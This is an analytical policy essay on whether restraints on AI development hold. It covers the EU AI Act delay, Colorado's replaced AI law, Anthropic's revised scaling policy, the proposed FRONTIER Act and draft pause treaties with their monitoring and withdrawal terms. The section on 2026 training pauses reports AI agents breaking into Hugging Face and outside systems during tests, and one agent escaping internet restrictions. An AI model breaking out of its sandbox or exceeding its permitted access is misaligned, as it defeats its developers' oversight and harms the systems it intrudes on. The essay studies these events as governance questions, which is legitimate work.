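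In November the Commission proposed a delay after all. Under the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the duties would start some time after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other guidance were available, or on a final date if that came first. The Commission did no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Parliament preferred fixed dates for predictability, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the final law has them. It delays the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for those built into regulated products. With fixed dates, the start doesn't depend on the Commission deciding that standards or guidance are available.

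The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late standards and slow national authorities. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but a timeline published by the Council of the EU shows that the Commission later moved this deadline to August 2026, the month the first duties were due to start. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several are now expected only by April 2027. To save time, the standards bodies agreed to skip the final vote on drafts that passed consultation, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional measure. Without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself how to comply.

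But the Commission already knew about this problem when it ruled out a pause. At the July briefing, a journalist pointed out that the standards would not be ready until the following summer, and the spokesman had no timetable. By November the deadline was closer and businesses had complained again in the Commission's consultations, but the main obstacle was the same.

Changing the dates took a Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of member states in the Council. According to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light*, Parliament and the Council wanted to finish before 2 August 2026, when the first duties would otherwise have applied. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives 27 July, six days before that deadline, as the date the law came into force.

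A supermajority clause might not have protected the old dates. Parliament backed the delay in March by 569 votes to 45, well over two-thirds of its 720 members. The final vote in June was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), so it fell short of two-thirds of all members.

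The delay also exempts some systems even after the new date. If the first unit of a high-risk system reaches the market before then, its provider can generally keep selling the system without meeting the duties until its design changes significantly. Each month of delay therefore exempts more systems. Delaying an AI pause would have the same effect if the pause exempted models that developers had already started training.

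### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law of May 2024 covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite expressing "reservations" (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). It was due to take effect in February 2026. After attempts to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025, Polis called a special session, in which legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026.

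On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the new date, Polis signed a replacement law. The 2024 Act will therefore never take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) notes. The new law drops the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The law keeps requirements on transparency, documentation and consumer rights.

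Technology companies had objected to the cost, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears that some would avoid doing business in the state. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the Act in court, and the Justice Department joined the challenge. Enterprise DNA reports that a judge put enforcement on hold in April, so by May legislators were replacing a law that the state could not enforce.

The change needed only an ordinary bill, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support from both parties. Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 Act, was one of the new bill's sponsors. That supports the view that legislators were correcting a flawed law, though he may also have settled for what he could still get.

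Colorado's new AI law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Enforcement also depends on rules that the attorney general has to write, as LawFuel points out, so it could slip again without another vote.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 worked much like an automatic trigger. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

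The company did meet one of these conditions in May 2025, when it activated the third of its safety levels for the relevant models at what it considers a reasonable cost. It had left the higher levels largely undefined, and in February 2026, before reaching them, it issued version 3.0 of the policy without the pledge to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the most significant update so far. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a published roadmap, whose goals are not binding, and a risk report every three to six months.

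Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change:

- Tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer studies take so much time that more powerful models are available before they finish.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were not stepping in as the company had hoped.
- Some of the higher safeguards may be impossible for one company. A report by the research institute RAND says that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

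Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it might not manage the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. The original pledge therefore relied partly on a forecast of what governments would do, and that forecast was wrong. This is a better reason to change the pledge than reluctance, but the old policy called for a pause in exactly this situation, where nobody can yet provide a safeguard.

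People disagree about whether the pledge was ever binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, says that the company could always revise the policy, and that the policy's text warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

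Anthropic could revise the policy without any outsider's consent, so the only deterrent was damage to its reputation. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. This damage was evidently not enough to deter Anthropic, which had kept to its policy when the safeguards were affordable and rewrote it when they seemed likely to become very expensive.

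### Rules that began on time

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, are closer to an AI slowdown than its high-risk duties are. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. These requirements have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission can now investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines.

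The chief executives had also asked in their letter for a delay to some of these rules, but the Omnibus did not change the enforcement powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. Within a month, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

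In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that such requests always come first and that investigations could follow. The Commission's powers began on time, but that doesn't mean it will use them against a developer that refuses to cooperate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate.

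These powers probably escaped the delay partly because the guidance was ready. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. The rules also affect far fewer companies than the high-risk duties do, and many of those companies are American, so there were fewer European businesses to object.

The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Opponents had only about five months between the law's adoption and the start of the ban. Few politicians would want to defend such systems, whereas a limit on frontier AI would have stronger opponents.

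### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Many technology companies supported that clause, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

The margin overstates opposition to the ban. A compromise to shorten it to five years had collapsed the day before, and once the clause was certain to fail, even Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. The Trump administration has since pursued the same aim by other means, including the Colorado lawsuit.

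The vote shows that the industry can lose, but it did not hold anyone to a planned restraint. States remained free to regulate AI or to abandon their own rules, as Colorado did ten months later.

### Training pauses in 2026

During a test in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had also found that its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

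An OpenAI agent got past the internet restrictions in a training run on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved a model planned for release in October, Reuters reported.

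These pauses were probably expensive, and the companies imposed them without any legal order. But the companies were responding to something that had just happened, so part of the benefit was immediate. They could prevent another break-in and reassure customers and investigators. In the pause example, suppose that 6 of the benefit of 15 arrives at once. A decision-maker with a β of 0.5 then values the pause at −10 + 6 + 4.5 = 0.5 and goes ahead without any commitment device. A pause planned against a danger that nobody has yet seen lacks this immediate benefit.

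The companies also decided when each pause would end. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August, and the next serious incident came 23 days later. The timing doesn't prove OpenAI restarted too early, but no outside body had the power to make it wait.

### Why the restraints changed

Late standards best explain the EU's delay. Consistent with this, the rules that had a finished code of practice began on time. But late standards do not explain why the Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025 and then proposed one in November, since it already knew about the problem in July. Present bias would produce this kind of reversal, although the Commission may have hoped in July that the standards would arrive sooner.

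Lobbying probably mattered in both the EU and Colorado. It explains more of the outcome in Colorado, where the legislature removed duties that companies disliked instead of just giving them more time. In the EU, companies got much of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems but none in enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

Competition matters most for Anthropic, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer. The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressure for Anthropic's new policy. thezvi considers this explanation oversimplified but not wrong.

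One test of a reasonable correction is whether it fixed the original problem. Colorado and Anthropic both changed the substance of their restraints, so they at least offered a different solution, even if a weaker one. The EU had the best excuse of the three, but its change looks more like procrastination because it kept most of the high-risk duties and moved the date.

In all three reversals, as with the Medicare board, the change came before the restraint took effect. An AI slowdown might therefore be less likely to be reversed if a modest version began soon after the law passed, so that officials and companies had already adapted to it when the stricter limits began. The EU's general-purpose rules roughly followed this pattern, since companies had duties for a year before enforcement began, but they are only one case.

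The high-risk duties are due to take effect in December 2027 and will again test whether a deadline holds. If the last standards arrive that April, companies will have about eight months to apply them. If the legislature then postpones the duties again, missing standards will no longer be a good explanation.

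## Proposed AI agencies, laws and treaties

A proposal to slow AI development can look strict but still leave the government free to change its mind. How firmly it binds the government depends on who decides, what happens if nobody acts, and how hard the proposal is to undo once adopted.

American bills that the present Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the Congress elected in November. Even with its new Democratic majority, that Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto by President Trump.

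### The commerce secretary's power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend work on a dangerous model. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action beyond referral to two House committees.

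The bill would let the commerce secretary stop a developer from training, releasing or internally using a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the bill lists, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

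A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. The secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. To keep a model suspended for a year, the secretary would need to issue a provisional order and a final order, then renew the final order three times. If the secretary failed to act at any one of these points, development would resume.

Most of the safeguards protect developers against an unnecessary suspension. A developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The summary describes no such procedure for people who think the secretary should have acted. The largest developers would have to hire licensed private auditors, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary, but the secretary could still decline to issue an order.

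These limits make the power a poor commitment device for a planned slowdown, though they make sense for emergencies, since one official should not be able to shut down a company indefinitely. In the pause example (a loss of 10 today, a gain of 15 one period later), a secretary with a β of 0.5 would refuse to issue the first order unless enough of the benefit was immediate, and would face the same temptation to refuse at every renewal. No other federal agency could step in if the secretary refused, because the Act would be the only means of restricting a model on these grounds.

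### Who would run the system

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary, to write the detailed rules and license the auditors. The secretary would keep the power to suspend models, and the president can dismiss the secretary, so the act would not delegate this power to a more cautious authority. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, giving it to a separate commission would add little protection.

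The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The under secretary could raise this threshold by regulation, but the bill provides no power to lower it. That could soon matter, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need only about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, and a new developer could train it without being covered.

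The Act's reporting and auditing duties may be harder for a president to neutralise because state attorneys general who opted in could enforce them in court, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A president can tell federal officials not to sue but cannot give that order to state officials. However, the sponsors' summary does not mention state enforcement of the emergency orders.

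In exchange, states could no longer impose their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, calls it a "bold bet" to displace the laws of California, New York and Illinois when the federal version might not survive review. It also objects that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections that were in their earlier draft. Employees could report a danger to the under secretary, but the Act would not stop their employer from firing them for it. The emergency power would be less useful if fear of being fired kept employees from reporting dangers.

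Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a charter authority funded by fees. Fees would free it from annual budget votes only if it could spend them without Congress's approval, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cannot do with the fees it collects. Fees could also create a conflict of interest, because a pause would cut the authority's income if developers paid for each model it approved.

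### What would expire

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have frozen state AI laws for three years. The time limit applied to this freeze, not to any restriction on AI. If Congress did nothing after three years, states could regulate again, so companies would need a new vote to extend the freeze.

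Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying* describes the FRONTIER Act as an updated version of the draft's commerce provisions. The Act's ban on state rules is narrower than the draft's, but the sponsors' summary gives no end date for it. If the federal rules proved weak, states would have to persuade Congress to let them regulate again.

Senate bill S. 2938 would bar anyone from releasing a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless they complied with the rules of an Energy Department testing programme. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* notes that the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Opponents could therefore end the restriction just by blocking renewal, as they did with the assault weapons ban.

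The bill by Sanders and Casar goes furthest. It would pause advanced AI development, and delay in setting up the new federal regulator would prolong the pause, so inaction would favour restraint. A president who wanted to end the pause would therefore have reason to staff the regulator quickly, and with people who favoured development.

The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, but a later Congress could repeal the ban by ordinary law. The ban might still last for some time, as California's moratorium on new reactors has, because nobody yet depends on superintelligence. However, Congress might repeal it if it expected superintelligence to give the United States a military advantage over a rival, a pressure that California's moratorium has not faced.

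The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much less binding than any of these bills. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that broke it would risk little beyond its reputation and the president's displeasure. The president could also lose interest in it.

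### A treaty with no end date

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which is meant to be much harder to leave. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

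The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that could amend the treaty only by consensus. Either country alone could therefore keep the limits in place, whereas keeping the whaling moratorium takes more than a quarter of the votes. But surprise inspections of suspected sites would also require consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and on data from the treaty's technical body.

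The withdrawal clause uses the "extraordinary events" wording of many arms treaties, but a withdrawing member would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After it withdrew, other countries could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force to stop it from building superintelligence.

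Surrendering its chips would stop a country from using the notice period to prepare for a race. Leaving would not give it the faster AI development it wanted without those chips.

However, the country would have to hand over its chips just after deciding that it needed them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, and threats against a nuclear-armed superpower would be even less credible. They mention stronger options that they left out of the draft:

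- The United States and China could each install switches that permanently shut down the other's chips.
- New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences.
- Members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a member left.

Mechanisms that let rival powers shut down each other's AI would allow them to penalize withdrawal from a treaty without going to war. But either power could also use them in an unrelated crisis, which could discourage both from joining.

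### A treaty that ends after five years

Finke proposes a more modest agreement among the NATO countries and China. Limits on training would start immediately and last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

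Under this plan, the limits would end unless governments agreed to keep them. A government that wanted faster development could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members, rather than all members, could approve the conditions, which would weaken this veto. But a powerful country that lost the vote might leave.

Members could leave on four months' notice. Finke bases this period on how fast a country outside the treaty could build a data centre and catch up. If no outsider could realistically do so, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

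The withdrawal clause is therefore meant for new threats from outside, not for members that tire of the limits. But a government that regretted the pause could call any large data centre abroad an extraordinary event and leave the treaty four months later.

| Proposal | Who decides | If nobody acts | Who can undo it | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act suspension | Commerce secretary | Development continues or resumes | Secretary, a court or Congress | None |
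| Sanders and Casar's ban | Congress | Pause lasts until a regulator is operating, ban stays | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of Congress | Time to pass a law |
| White House accord | Companies | Development continues | Any signatory | None |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | United States and China at first | Limits continue | Council by consensus, or a member by leaving | 12 months to leave |
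| Finke's agreement | Its members | Limits end after five years | Members together, or one by leaving | 4 months to leave |

### Why a pause may become harder to keep

Notice periods do nothing about secret breaches. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), argues that such breaches become more dangerous the longer a pause lasts. It models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to pause, but either can continue in secret.

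The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which here means learning from the leader's advances. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn as the follower approaches. If the speeds stay constant, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months, where G is the gap, a is the amount its own research closes each month, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the gap is 100, a is 3.4 and δ is 0.133. The follower initially closes almost 17 points a month, which would erase the gap in six months. But halfway there it closes only about 10 a month, and near the end little more than 3, so it needs about 12 months.

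That gives the leader time to discover the breach and restart its own programme. But in Gan's full model, this time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep acquiring computing power. Their computing power doubles every six months, which doubles their research capacity every year. The gap between the two countries' AI models stays the same, but a secret programme launched later can close it faster. Over two years, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months.

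Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a secret programme and whether both countries would pay for it. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if they race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if the other discovers it in time and restarts. If p is the probability of timely discovery, cheating pays no better than complying when

3.2 − 2.2p ≤ 2.5

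so p has to be at least 32 per cent. When the other country has less time to respond, monitoring has to be more intensive to reach that probability. But neither country will pay more than 1.5 for it, which is what it gains from cooperating instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
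| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Finke's five-year term and the pause in Plan A, from 2035 to 2040, are both more than three times as long as those 18.9 months. Plan A is a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case.

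Present bias would make such an agreement even harder to sustain. Suppose countries pay for monitoring at once and receive all of Gan's other payoffs later. A government with a β of 0.5 would then count the gain of 1.5 as 0.75, less than the 0.86 that monitoring costs at the start, and would not sign. It would need a β of at least 0.57 to sign at the start and 0.8 to keep paying after a year. (This extension is not Gan's.)

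### How much to trust the dates

Gan presents the payoffs, the monitoring cost and the catch-up time as illustrations, not estimates. The date when cooperation fails is very sensitive to some of them:

| Change to the example | Last month when cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Restarting takes two months instead of none | 10.9 |
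| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worthwhile |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm, and it fixes the leader's breakout time at 12 months. If that time also shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation may fail after 12.4 months. The model treats each review separately, so it leaves out the possibility that countries comply now to protect later cooperation.

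The most questionable assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. In the same simulation, the leader restarts after the planned three-year pause and still reaches the most advanced level first. If reaching that level first is what matters, the follower gains little by cheating. Gan's dates apply only if a temporary lead is also valuable, for example because a country could use it to attack.

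The leader's threat to restart may also not be credible. In the scenario behind Gan's calibration, a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let its rival advance than join the race, so the prospect of being discovered does not deter the rival. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation then works for about four months.

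Even so, the basic mechanism is plausible, and a treaty could address its cause, the growth of computing power. Gan takes this growth as given, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require new chips to be tracked and kept in monitored facilities. If that worked, a secret programme could not use them, and its catch-up time would shrink more slowly. But the chips would still be on the country's own territory, so its government could seize them openly. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI.

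### Keeping the option to pause

Barnett, who helped to write the draft treaty, also looks at how a government could be unable to slow AI down by the time it decides to. Today, training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors can find, but running a finished model takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, a government therefore has to control far more equipment, and there is no known way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

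Some of these changes would be easier to reverse than others. Barnett thinks governments could still overcome AI companies' political influence or other states' refusal to allow inspections. Recovering chips that had spread to many small owners would be difficult, and undoing algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible. He recommends acting early because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

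This challenges the pause example's assumption that a pause is just as useful one period later. If waiting lets chips spread and algorithms improve, each postponement makes the next pause more burdensome or less effective. Repeated postponement could eventually make a government right that a pause is no longer worthwhile.

Barnett's recommendations are much milder than a pause. Governments would locate existing chips, require new chips to report their location, keep chip production in a few countries, and develop ways to check how chips are being used. They would also require developers to report dangerous capabilities and start sharing information with rivals.

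Such preparations don't commit anyone to a pause, but they could make one easier to carry out. Suppose they reduce its cost from 10 to 7. When the time came, a government with a β of 0.5 would value the pause at −7 + 7.5 = 0.5 and go ahead without a commitment device. One period earlier, it would value that pause at 0.5 × (15 − 7) = 4. If it knew that it would refuse to pause without the preparations, it would pay up to 4 for them. A naive government would also refuse without them, but because it expects to pause anyway, it would pay only 1.5.

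### The risk of fixing the wrong rule

The main argument against binding early is that today's lawmakers may limit the wrong thing. Both the FRONTIER Act and the draft treaty use computing power as a measure of danger, but a government could keep its promise to cap computing power while the danger kept growing. Finke points out that developers could make progress under a cap by improving their data and algorithms. They might also spread a large training run across many small sites, or make a model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem.

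The rule could also be too strict. The draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is below the amount used to train some models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. If the true threshold is much higher, the treaty would prohibit a lot of harmless work. Raising the limit would require the consent of both the United States and China, and the country that lost less from it could demand concessions in return.

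Suppose the rule in the pause example has an even chance of targeting the right danger. If it does, the pause is worth 5 to an unbiased observer. If not, the pause achieves nothing and is worth −10. A pause that nobody can cancel is then worth −2.5 on average, so even a perfectly patient government should reject it. If a government with a β of 0.5 can cancel at will, the pause never happens and is worth 0. But if an independent body learns beforehand whether the rule is right, and can cancel the pause only if the rule is wrong, the pause is worth 2.5 on average.

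In this example, it is better to bind the government to a procedure for correcting the rule than to a fixed number. The draft treaty partly does this by letting its technical body change definitions and methods, subject to the Executive Council's veto. Finke's plan would start the limits at once but set the conditions for ending them only after researchers have seen the limits in operation. The FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to revoke an auditor's licence if new technology made the auditor's methods obsolete. But whoever can correct the rule can also weaken it, and the FRONTIER Act would give that power to an official whom the commerce secretary appoints.

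Barnett's preparations carry less of this risk because knowing where the chips are would be useful for many different rules. They could still be the wrong preparations if a new method made large chip clusters unnecessary. Barnett considers this speculative but thinks it would be almost impossible to reverse.
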